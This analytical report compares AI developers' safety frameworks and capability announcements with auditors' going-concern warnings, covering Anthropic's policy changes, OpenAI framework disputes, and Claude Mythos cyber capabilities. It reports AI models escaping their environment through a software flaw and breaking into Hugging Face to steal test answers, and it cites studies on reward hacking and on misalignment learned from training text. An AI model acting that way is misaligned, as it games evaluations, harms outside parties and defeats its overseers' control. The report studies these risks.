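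Anthropic's underlying worry was competition. It argued that if one developer stopped while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that a board member contrasted the new flexibility with tying the company to the mast.

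Critics disagreed about how bad this was. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) concluded that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now release models whenever its own arguments seemed reasonable to it. He still thought it more honest to break the commitments officially than to break them silently later. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The organizers cited the February decision, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026).

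Anthropic's third reason is the most persuasive, but it shows only that the company seemed unable to keep its old promise while continuing to compete. Anthropic could always have kept the promise by stopping. The disagreement is therefore about whether the world is safer with a careful company at the front of the field than with that same company stopped. Amodei argues that it is, because a leader can pull others toward better practices, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The ambiguity of the tests is a weaker reason for dropping the promise, because unclear evidence gives a company more room to decide in its own favor, which makes a firm commitment more important.

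Anthropic can still pause without having promised to, as it showed with the November delay. Amodei said the delay might last longer if the company's progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. But a rival, an employee or a government can no longer predict from the policy when Anthropic will stop. The policy is also harder to follow because it changes so often. Anthropic revised it four times between early April and early July 2026, as many times as in the two and a half years up to and including version 3.0.

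### Did OpenAI follow its own rules?

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking its own framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. If a model is High in cybersecurity and OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale, the framework calls for safeguards against the model deceiving OpenAI or working against it. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have introduced these safeguards.

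OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, because the framework required these safeguards only for a High model that also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, and that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for independent work. The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

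The critics have the better case on the wording. The framework's table mentions long-range autonomy in the column that describes the danger, but does not make it a condition in the column that lists the required safeguards. OpenAI's reading is still a reasonable account of the rule's purpose, because a model that cannot act alone for long is less able to escape its developer's control.

OpenAI also applied opposite standards of proof to the two parts of its decision. It treated the model as High because it could not rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because proxy tests had not demonstrated it, even though the company said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. If OpenAI had applied the first standard to both questions, it would probably have needed the extra safeguards.

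The second dispute followed the break-in at Hugging Face. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and classified as High, and a more capable unreleased model. They used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) quoted several experts who thought the incident met OpenAI's definition of Critical, which would have required a halt to development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident did not meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

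OpenAI did not directly answer whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the definition covered the models but saw how OpenAI might disagree. One part of the definition requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this case may not have included the most severe.

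When OpenAI declared Astra Critical in September, it called Astra the first model it had placed at that level, so it had not placed either of the Hugging Face models there. That may be the right reading of a demanding definition. But a model broke into another company without human direction and still fell below the threshold, so either the threshold is very high or OpenAI interpreted it generously.

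Some Astra training continued in August under stricter controls. Whether this broke the promise to halt depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching Critical. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI also said it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. That update was late, since OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026) and judged Astra by the old one two weeks later.

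### What departing staff said

Employees are among the few people who could know that a developer withheld a warning. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises regular staff access to unredacted Risk Reports and says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

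Several safety staff spoke out in autumn 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the newsletter *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026). Coxon later spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, where more than 100 people called for a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and described its culture as "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI publishes many of its threshold decisions in those reports.

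OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10% but judged the current models to be low-risk. In a November essay that partly addressed the critics, Amodei admitted to many mistakes, defended the company's overall record and proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next. Nolan reported that Anthropic would try a 14-day wait itself and was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work.

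As reported, Coxon and Robinson criticized the companies' general behavior. That is a serious charge from people with inside knowledge, but it is not evidence that a company found a dangerous capability and kept quiet about it.

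## Do going-concern opinions cause the bankruptcies they warn of?

Some going-concern opinions probably do push companies into bankruptcy, but nobody knows how many. In the most detailed US analysis, a warning raises a company's chance of going bankrupt within a year by somewhere between 0.3 and 10 percentage points on average. The estimate depends on how much auditors know that the public doesn't, which researchers can't observe. The analysis also assumes that a warning never saves a company, which is doubtful.

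### How a warning can bring down a company

The damage comes from how people react to the opinion. A bank may charge more or refuse to renew a loan, a rating agency may downgrade the company's debt, and suppliers may want cash up front. Customers may leave too, which strengthens the company's competitors, as a lawyer quoted by Papakostas and colleagues pointed out. Auditors also treat lost customers and withdrawn credit as signs of trouble, so the reactions to one warning can become evidence for the next.

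Lenders can bring down a sound company even if each of them behaves sensibly. Suppose ten lenders each lend a company $10 million. The business is worth $120 million if it keeps running but only $60 million if it has to sell its assets quickly. If all ten lenders wait, they all get their money back. If they all demand repayment at once, the company has to sell its assets, and the first six to be paid could take the full $60 million. A lender that expects the others to demand repayment therefore has a reason to do so first, whatever it thinks of the business. A going-concern opinion can start such a rush because all the lenders can read it at the same time, and each knows that the others can too.

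Researchers have measured the effect on new loans fairly well. *The information role of audit opinions in debt contracting* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2016) compared US loans made in the year after a modified audit opinion (one with added explanation) with loans made after a clean one. Borrowers with a modified opinion paid 0.17 percentage points more interest on average. After a going-concern opinion the difference was 1.07 percentage points, while a note about an accounting change made no difference. Loans after modified opinions were also smaller and more likely to require collateral.

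Lenders also changed the loan conditions. According to a summary by HKUST (2018), the researchers' university in Hong Kong, loans after a modified opinion had 3.8% fewer financial covenants, which are conditions tied to accounting figures such as the ratio of debt to equity. They had 4.2% more general covenants, which don't rely on the accounts and may restrict asset sales, for example. Such restrictions could hinder a rescue, because selling assets is a common way to raise cash.

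An extra 107 basis points on a $50 million loan comes to $535,000 a year. That is a significant cost, but it would rarely bankrupt a company that can borrow $50 million. However, the comparison covers only companies that got a new loan. It leaves out companies that every bank turned down, and being refused a loan is more dangerous than paying a higher rate.

Existing loans can be a bigger threat. Some contracts raise the interest rate automatically when the borrower receives a going-concern opinion. Menon and Williams (2016), in *Audit Report Restrictions in Debt Covenants*, studied a stricter clause that forbids the borrower from receiving one. A company with this clause can break its loan agreement by receiving the opinion, even if it hasn't missed a payment, and the bank may then be able to demand full repayment.

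Banks usually don't go that far. *Qualified audit opinions and debt contracting* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2012), an earlier draft of the loan research, cites a study in which borrowers breached at least one covenant on 30% of loans. Lenders most often responded by waiving the breach or renegotiating the loan. The study covered covenants of all kinds, and a bank may be less forgiving when an auditor has just doubted that the borrower will survive.

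Part of the lenders' reaction is learning. *The information role of audit opinions in debt contracting* concludes that going-concern opinions give lenders new information about credit risk, even though banks can already see private information about their borrowers. If a bank had been charging too little interest and raises its rate to a fair level, a company that can't afford the increase may fail. Researchers count the opinion as a cause of that failure, so the inducement effect includes such cases as well as the different case of a panic that destroys a healthy business.

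### Why matched companies may not really match

Companies with going-concern opinions would go bankrupt more often than others even if nobody read the opinions, as long as auditors were reasonably good at identifying weak companies. The ideal test would be to issue warnings at random to half of a group of doubtful companies, but no regulator would allow it.

The usual substitute is to match each warned company with an unwarned one that has similar losses, debts and size, then see which group goes bankrupt more often. But the matched companies tend to differ in ways their published figures don't show. When those figures are nearly the same, the auditor who warned may well have done so because of something they saw inside the company, such as a letter from the bank.

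In the United States, *Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy* (2022) found that warned companies were more likely to declare bankruptcy than distressed companies without a warning. The gap widened around the time of the Enron scandal and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but not in the global financial crisis. This is a little surprising if warnings cause bankruptcies mainly by making banks less willing to lend, since banks were shortest of money in the financial crisis. Perhaps credit was so scarce then that companies without a warning couldn't borrow either. Auditors may also have changed which companies they warned after Enron, so that the wider gap had little to do with how lenders reacted.

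Belgian research also supports a self-fulfilling effect, most directly in Vanstraelen (2003), *Going-Concern Opinions, Auditor Switching, and the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Effect*, although an earlier Belgian study found no evidence of one. Most of the Belgian evidence is about private companies, which may be more vulnerable to the effect. Hardies, Vandenhaute and Breesch (2018), in *An Analysis of Auditors' Going-Concern Reporting Accuracy in Private Firms*, point out that private companies have fewer sources of finance than listed ones. Private companies also publish less information apart from their accounts, so a bank has less to weigh against the auditor's doubts.

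Research in the United Kingdom and Australia has found little sign that going-concern opinions cause bankruptcies. These results are in one way more informative than positive ones, because a higher failure rate among warned companies could come from harm done by the warnings or from auditors' private knowledge of which companies were weaker. If warned companies fail no more often than their matches, auditors probably have little private knowledge and warnings probably do little harm, unless warnings also save about as many companies as they bring down.

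The sample also has to be big enough to detect a difference in bankruptcy rates. Suppose a warning raises the rate from 5% to 8%. With 200 companies in each group, a researcher would expect 10 bankruptcies without the warning and 16 with it, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

Countries may also differ in how much lenders depend on audit reports. In Indonesia, researchers found that modified opinions did not raise interest rates, and suggested that banks there rely more on their relationships with borrowers. A bank that already knows about a company's troubles has less reason to react when the auditor describes them.

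Bankruptcy followed only 7.8% of the Dutch opinions within three years, so the warnings can't have bankrupted more than 7.8% of the companies in that time. Bosman argues that the results challenge the idea of a strong self-fulfilling effect, and they do rule out the idea that a going-concern opinion usually causes bankruptcy within three years. They don't show whether the warnings caused a few of these bankruptcies or most of them.

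The same check applies to the larger of the two US datasets described earlier, from Carson and colleagues. Only 1.7% of the warnings in it were followed by bankruptcy within a year, so the warnings can't have raised the bankruptcy rate over that year by more than 1.7 percentage points.

### A hidden variable for what auditors know

To address the problem of private knowledge, Papakostas and colleagues start with a causal diagram that connects the auditor's private information, the going-concern opinion and the bankruptcy. One arrow runs from the private information to the opinion, because auditors act on what they know. Another runs from the private information to bankruptcy, because a company with hidden problems is more likely to fail. The third runs from the opinion to bankruptcy and represents the inducement effect. No arrow runs from bankruptcy to the other two, because bankruptcy comes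 last.

Researchers can't see the private information. If they could, they could compare companies with the same private information and public figures, and any remaining link between warnings and bankruptcies would be the effect of the warning. They could instead look for an "instrument", something that changes how readily an auditor warns but has no other connection with bankruptcy. Papakostas and colleagues doubt that a good one exists, because companies choose their own auditors.

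Belgium may offer a way to test whether going-concern opinions cause bankruptcies. Companies there have to hire an audit firm for three years at a time, so a company's threat to leave its auditor is more credible in the third year than in the first two. If auditors warn less in the third year for that reason alone, the difference in warnings between years would be partly independent of the companies' health.

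Without an instrument, Papakostas and colleagues represent the private information by a single hidden number, *u*. A positive *u* is bad news and a negative *u* is good news. For a company with given public figures, they write

chance of a warning = Φ(*g* + *u*),

chance of bankruptcy after a warning = Φ(*b*₁ + *u*),

chance of bankruptcy without a warning = Φ(*b*₀ + *u*).

Φ is a standard function that turns any number into a probability, with larger numbers giving higher probabilities. *g*, *b*₁ and *b*₀ depend on the company's public figures, which include its assets, debts, cash, share price and credit rating. The same *u* appears in all three lines, so bad news makes both a warning and a bankruptcy more likely.

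The researchers then use a machine-learning model to estimate how often similar companies fall into each of three groups: warned and bankrupt, bankrupt without a warning, and warned but surviving. These estimates give three equations, which the researchers can solve for *g*, *b*₁ and *b*₀ once they assume how widely *u* varies. Finally, they average over *u* and compare the chance of bankruptcy with and without a warning.

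The data can't show how widely *u* varies, so Papakostas and colleagues run a sensitivity analysis, repeating the calculation under different assumptions. The more private information they assume, the more of the link between warnings and bankruptcies it explains, and the less they can attribute to the warning itself.

An example makes the assumptions easier to judge. Suppose a company would have a 2% chance of bankruptcy if its auditor had no private information, but the auditor has fairly bad private news about it. About one company in six would have news as bad or worse. If auditors know very little extra (a spread, or standard deviation, of 0.1), this news raises the chance to only 2.5%. With a spread of 0.5 it rises to 6%, and with a spread of 1 to 15%.

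| Assumed private information | Average risk if no company is warned | Average risk if every company is warned | Increase in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Very little** (spread 0.1) | 1.5% | 11.5% | 10.0 (7.1 to 12.9) |
| **A moderate amount** (0.5) | 1.8% | 6.0% | 4.1 (2.7 to 5.6) |
| **A lot** (1.0) | 2.2% | 2.9% | 0.7 (0.4 to 1.0) |
| **A lot, mostly bad news** (1.05) | 2.3% | 2.6% | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.5) |
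| **A lot, mostly good news** (0.9) | 2.0% | 4.9% | 2.8 (1.8 to 4.0) |
| **Usually almost none, occasionally decisive** (0.64) | 2.2% | 4.5% | 2.3 (2.2 to 2.9) |

(The figures without warnings are the average risk with warnings minus the increase, before rounding.)

These are averages over every company-year in the data, although auditors issued warnings in only about 7% of them. The 4.1 points are therefore the estimated effect of warning every company, including thousands that no auditor would warn. The effect on the companies that received warnings could be quite different, and is probably larger in percentage points because those companies are weaker.

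### Which assumption is most believable?

The last row of the table seems closest to how audits work. In that row, the auditor knows almost nothing that outsiders don't in 90% of cases. In 5%, the auditor has news bad enough to raise the estimated chance of bankruptcy from 2% to 48%, and in the other 5%, equally strong good news. Most audits presumably turn up no great surprise about a company's survival, but occasionally an auditor learns that the bank won't renew the loan. This is a judgment about auditing that the data can't confirm.

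An older statistical method, the bivariate probit model, does estimate the amount of private information from the data, but only by assuming an exact mathematical form for the relationships. Papakostas and colleagues doubt that the form is right. The model gave a correlation of 0.42 between the hidden influences on warnings and those on bankruptcies, which they treat as equivalent to a spread of about 0.5, the moderate assumption. But earlier in their paper they give the spread as √(*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)) for a correlation *ρ*, which comes to 0.85 here. This is closer to the assumption that auditors know a lot, and would put the increase well below 4 points.

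Research on predicting defaults also suggests that the effect is small. Gutiérrez and colleagues found that adding going-concern opinions to a model with stock-market data helped it predict only 4.4% more defaults. The gain should have been bigger if auditors knew a great deal that the market didn't, or if the opinions caused many defaults, because a warning that causes a default also predicts it. The small gain is therefore some evidence against both explanations. It isn't decisive, since the study covered defaults rather than bankruptcies alone, and the companies were not the same.

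Papakostas and colleagues conclude that at least some companies probably went bankrupt because of a warning, and that auditors' private information would have to be extreme to rule this out. The estimate of 0.3 points is weak evidence of any effect, even though none of the intervals in the table includes zero. The method does not allow a warning to reduce the chance of bankruptcy for any type of company, so the estimated average effect can approach zero but not fall below it. If the true average effect were zero, random errors in the estimates could still produce a small positive number.

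The researchers also tested their method on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. In one simulation, a warning multiplied the chance of bankruptcy by 3.1 on average. With the correct assumption about how much private information auditors have, the method gave 3.3. When the researchers assumed far too little, it gave 11.3, so the machine learning can't correct for a wrong assumption about what auditors know.

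Papakostas and colleagues found the largest increases in bankruptcy risk among larger companies with heavy debts and a credit rating from the agency S&P. Under the moderate assumption, a warning raised the average chance of bankruptcy in this group from 7.3% to 19.3%. This fits the mechanism well, since a company with more debt has more loan clauses to break and a rated company has a rating to lose. The researchers count it as support because they had not set the model to search for these features. However, they assume that auditors' private information varies equally for every company, and auditors may learn more than usual about a heavily indebted one, for example from its talks with banks. Some of the estimated effect would then reflect that extra knowledge rather than the warning.

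### Why risk ratios mislead for safe companies

Under the moderate assumption, a going-concern opinion raises the average chance of bankruptcy from 1.8% to 6.0%, a little more than threefold. Calculating the ratio for each company and then averaging those ratios gives a much larger figure, 34, because the ratios for very safe companies are very high.

| Under the moderate assumption | Chance without a warning | Chance with a warning | Increase in percentage points | Average ratio |
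|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Apple, 2001** | 0.1% | 2.4% | 2.3 | 247 |
| **Blockbuster, 2009** | 2.9% | 10.7% | 7.8 | 4.2 |

Apple's ratio is almost 60 times Blockbuster's, but the warning adds less than a third as much to Apple's risk of bankruptcy as to Blockbuster's. Apple's ratio of 247 is an average over many plausible values, so it doesn't equal 2.4 divided by 0.1, which is 24. In some of those values, Apple's chance of bankruptcy without a warning is close to zero, and dividing by a number that small gives a huge result. The 95% interval is also wide, from 11 to 1,392.

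The Apple figure is also hypothetical, because Apple did not receive a going-concern opinion in 2001. Few companies that did receive one looked much like Apple, so the figure extrapolates from companies in far worse shape. Blockbuster, which received a warning in 2009, is a better guide to what warnings do in practice.

Ratios have a better use in a second test, which asks how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the whole link between warnings and bankruptcies. If a warned company is *R* times as likely to go bankrupt as an unwarned company with the same public figures, the answer is

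*E* = *R* + √(*R*(*R* − 1)).

For Blockbuster, *R* was about 8, so *E* is about 15.5. To explain the link without any inducement, a hidden fact would need a 15-fold association with both warnings and bankruptcies. Most kinds of hidden fact would not be linked that strongly to both, but a bank's private refusal to renew a loan might be. The formula does not show whether auditors ever find such a fact.

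### Can a warning save a company?

Any company would fall into one of four groups if we could see what happened to it both with and without a warning.

| | Would survive without a warning | Would fail without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Would survive with a warning** | Safe either way | Saved by the warning |
| **Would fail with a warning** | Brought down by the warning | Fails either way |

Papakostas and colleagues assume that the "saved" group is empty. They call it an uncontroversial belief that going-concern opinions never reduce the risk of bankruptcy. If they are right, the rise in risk equals the share of companies that warnings bring down. If they are wrong,

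rise in risk = share brought down − share saved.

A rise of 4 percentage points could then mean that warnings caused 4 companies in 100 to fail and saved none, or that they caused 10 to fail and saved 6.

The assumption is also stronger than the one in their model, which requires only that warnings don't reduce the *average* risk among companies with the same public figures. That could be true even if warnings saved some of those companies, as long as they caused at least as many others to fail. The bivariate probit model, which has no such requirement, produced negative estimates for some companies, meaning that warnings were estimated to reduce their risk. Papakostas and colleagues treat those estimates as unreasonable. They may be right, because the method is unstable with samples of this size, but warnings that sometimes helped would also produce negative estimates.

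A warning could plausibly help a company. The board may finally close a loss-making factory, and shareholders may put in money once they realize the business could disappear. Breaking a loan agreement can also prompt changes. The 2012 draft by Chen and colleagues cites research in which companies that broke covenants were more likely to replace their chief executive and restructure, and spent less on new investment. A breach can let a bank shut a company down or demand changes, and banks more often renegotiate. Nogler also linked debt restructuring after a going-concern opinion to a later return to a clean opinion.

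Japan provides the most detailed evidence that companies act on a warning. Since March 2003, the management of a listed Japanese company has had to disclose substantial doubt about its survival in a note to the accounts, together with a plan to fix the problem. Saruyama and Xu (2019), in *Going Concern Notes, Downsizing, and Exit*, compared 446 companies' first notes with 19,863 company-years without one. Over the following year, and allowing for differences in finances and share prices, companies with a note cut more than the others did:

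- total assets by an extra 19.8%;
- borrowings by an extra 18.2%;
- staff by an extra 12.4%.

Troubled companies without a going-concern note made much smaller cuts, even after losing money for two years in a row. Japanese companies traditionally avoid layoffs until that point. Saruyama and Xu estimate that, without the notes, the companies that received them would have reduced their debts somewhat but made no significant cuts to their assets or staff. A public admission of danger may have helped managers justify cuts that employees and creditors would otherwise have resisted.

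But the companies with notes also failed more often. Of the 446, 31 (7%) filed for bankruptcy in the following year, while only 26 companies without a note went bankrupt. Profitability kept falling in the companies with notes, although Saruyama and Xu estimate that it would have recovered without them. They also estimate that a note raised the chance of bankruptcy by 5.9 percentage points, from a level not significantly different from zero.

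That starting point is hard to believe. More than half of these companies had lost money for two years running, and some owed more than they owned. It is much more likely that managers wrote the notes because they knew of dangers that the published figures didn't fully show. Saruyama and Xu write that their method is robust to omitted variables, but it adjusts only for differences they could measure, so it can't distinguish a company that failed because of the note from one that was going to fail anyway.

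For the same reason, the study doesn't prove that the notes saved any companies. The downsizing may have rescued some, but it may have come too late for others or damaged businesses that could have recovered. Japanese law also required a plan along with the note, so the planning requirement may have caused some of the cuts. And managers wrote the notes themselves, so they could have decided to shrink the company before disclosing their doubts. Still, the large changes that followed make it hard to accept that a warning can never help.

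### A warning changes its own score

An auditor's warning counts as a correct prediction if it causes a bankruptcy and as a false alarm if it prevents one. This can distort the auditor's error rates a good deal.

Suppose three auditors each warn 100 companies, 20 of which would fail if not warned. Each auditor also has 10 other clients that fail after receiving no warning. The auditors are equally good at spotting trouble and differ only in how their warnings affect the companies.

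| | Warnings have no effect | Warnings bring down 8 more companies | Warnings save 8 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warned companies that fail** | 20 | 28 | 12 |
| **Precision** | 20% | 28% | 12% |
| **Hit rate** | 67% | 74% | 55% |

The auditor whose warnings do the most damage scores best on both measures, and the one whose warnings save companies scores worst. If a fourth auditor's warnings caused 8 companies to fail and saved 8 others, it would score the same as if its warnings had no effect, even though they changed the outcome for 16 companies.

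This could matter for the US figures. In Papakostas and colleagues' data, 18% of warnings were followed by bankruptcy within a year. If a warning added 4 points to a company's risk, only about 14% of the warned companies would have gone bankrupt without it. If it added 10 points, only about 8% would have, and the warnings would have caused more than half of the bankruptcies they appeared to predict. If it added 0.7 points, the correction would be barely noticeable. These estimates are rough because they use the average increase for all companies.

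The auditor of Six Flags, an amusement-park company, warned in 2009 and the company went bankrupt, so this is one of the apparently correct predictions. Under the moderate assumption, a warning raised the chance of bankruptcy for a company with Six Flags' public figures from 3.7% to 5.2%. If warnings never save a company, about 3 in 10 of the companies like Six Flags that fail after a warning would have survived without it. Under an assumption close to the last row of the earlier table, with mostly no private news and occasionally very bad news, the share is closer to 1 in 16. Nobody can tell whether Six Flags itself would have survived without the warning.

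Hardies and colleagues write "misclassification" instead of "error" partly because a warning may help a company survive, in which case the auditor is not to blame. They still use company failure as an imperfect but reasonable benchmark for comparing auditors. The comparison works if every auditor's warnings have similar effects, but less well if one auditor's clients depend on a single nervous bank and another's have shareholders who can put in more money.

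Comparisons over time have the same weakness. After the Swedish regulator began punishing missed warnings, auditors issued warnings before a larger share of bankruptcies. If some of the extra warnings caused bankruptcies, those cases would have raised the share even if auditors had become no better at spotting trouble.

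## What follows when a developer announces a dangerous capability?

A going-concern opinion can bankrupt the company it describes, because lenders read it and stop lending. Capability thresholds have no direct counterpart to this inducement effect, because announcing a model's capability doesn't change the model. A model that can break into computer networks is just as good at it before its developer announces the fact as after.

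But people worry about a capability because of the harm it could lead to, and an announcement can make that harm more or less likely by changing what other people do.

| Reaction to the announcement | Effect on the warning | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers** try to get the model or copy what it does | Fulfills it | One good historical case, very little on AI |
| **Rivals** build an equally capable model sooner | Fulfills it | Little beyond the timing of releases |
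| **Defenders** fix weaknesses before attackers find them | Defeats it | Good on the fixes, poor on how many the announcement caused |
| **Governments** restrict the model | Mostly defeats it, but can also hinder defenders | Two detailed cases from June 2026 |
| **Later models** learn from text about dangerous AI | Fulfills some warnings about behavior, probably does neither for warnings about skill | Experiments, mostly far from real products |

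### Drawing attackers' attention

An attacker who doesn't know whether AI can find a way into a bank's systems has to spend time and money finding out. A developer that announces a successful test removes that doubt and shows attackers which company's model is worth stealing.

The best evidence that warnings can draw attackers' interest to a dangerous capability comes from terrorism. In *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive* (2004), the journalist Alan Cullison described a 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader. Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda then looked into such weapons but never carried out a biological attack, so the warnings prompted its interest without providing the ability.

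For AI, the evidence is much thinner. According to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, US officials feared that a group with links to China had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model. It was unclear which group, or how it got in. Even if the report is right, a foreign intelligence service would probably have been interested in a leading developer's best model without an announcement. Amateurs and small criminal groups seem more likely to get the idea from the news.

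Measuring an announcement's effect would require comparing thefts and malicious requests before and after it. No developer appears to have published such a comparison.

### Teaching later models to misbehave

Developers train models on text from the web, which includes news and research about AI systems that deceive people or resist control. A model might learn from this text that AI systems normally behave that way.

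Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training fairly small models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Models that saw extra documents about misbehaving AI gave misaligned answers more often, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. An earlier Anthropic experiment, *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), found a similar effect on whether models cheat on their tasks, although training like that used for commercial products removed the most severe behavior.

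These experiments used far more text on one theme than a single announcement would add to the web. They also tested how a model behaves, while most capability thresholds concern what it can do. A model doesn't learn to attack a browser by reading that another model has done so, though detailed instructions might help. A developer worried about this can filter its training data, which is much easier than keeping a danger secret.

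### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The company wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted better safeguards before making such models generally available.

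Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and the claims about exploitation were more alarming. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a program remotely overnight, and had a complete attack by morning.

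Outsiders could check little of this at first. Software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. It published cryptographic fingerprints for some of them so that it could later prove it had known about those flaws in April.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Tests from outside Anthropic support the company's claims about exploiting flaws. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gathered results from about fifteen benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in developing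 exploits. Schneier's objection was about finding flaws rather than exploiting them, so he and Anthropic could both be right.

### Who got access, and what defenders fixed

Anthropic gave the model to 11 named partners and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software, with up to $100 million in free use. In June it extended access to about 150 more (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to repair their software before anyone else had an equally capable model.

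Companies that could repair their own software did well. According to the May update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. The latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

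Open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, was harder to fix. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities, and 629 of them, or about 12%, had been patched, according to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard.

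In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public records about five months into the project and found that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws while the detailed ledger listed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Claude's ratings had looked much better in an early check in April, when hired experts agreed with them exactly in 89% of 198 reports. Given the gap between Claude's and the maintainers' ratings, Anthropic's counts of serious open-source flaws are probably too high when they rely on Claude's own ratings.

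If the figure of 421 was right, maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month between Garrity's check and November. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to work through the other 4,458. This estimate is rough because Anthropic misses some patches, and because many reports went out without an independent check, so some of the reported flaws won't need fixing. Still, a head start of a few months was clearly too short for much open-source software. A patch can also help attackers for a while by showing them where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn known flaws into attacks on machines whose owners hadn't yet installed the fix.

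These repairs are better evidence that restricted access helped than that the announcement did, because Anthropic could have given its partners the model in private, though 50 organizations probably wouldn't have kept the secret for long. The announcement may have helped everyone else. Anthropic wrote that the project had spurred many other organizations to check their software with models already on the market. Epoch AI also recorded a spike in severe flaws reported by 21 major software organizations, but it can't tell how much of the spike came from the publicity, the partners' work or the spread of better models.

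A commentary from CEPA, a foreign-policy institute, later argued that people had overstated the added risk, citing the absence of demonstrable harm. But Anthropic didn't release the model freely in April. It held the model back while partners repaired their software, so an absence of attacks could mean either that the warning was wrong or that it worked.

### Did rivals move faster?

Rival engineers learn from an announcement that a goal is within reach, and their executives learn that customers will want it. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview gave rivals little technical help. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had not trained the model specifically for hacking, and that its skill came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and independent work. Every leading developer was already pursuing those improvements.

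OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers on 26 June, 80 days after Anthropic's announcement. Developers usually need months to plan, train and test a leading model, so OpenAI had probably begun work on it before April. No public evidence shows that OpenAI sped up because of Mythos, but companies keep their plans secret, so this is only weak evidence that it didn't.

Some competitors helped with the defense. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all develop their own AI models, were among the first partners.

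### Why the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models

On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions, including Claude Fable 5, a public version with strong safeguards against hacking. The other version, Claude Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either version, including Anthropic employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

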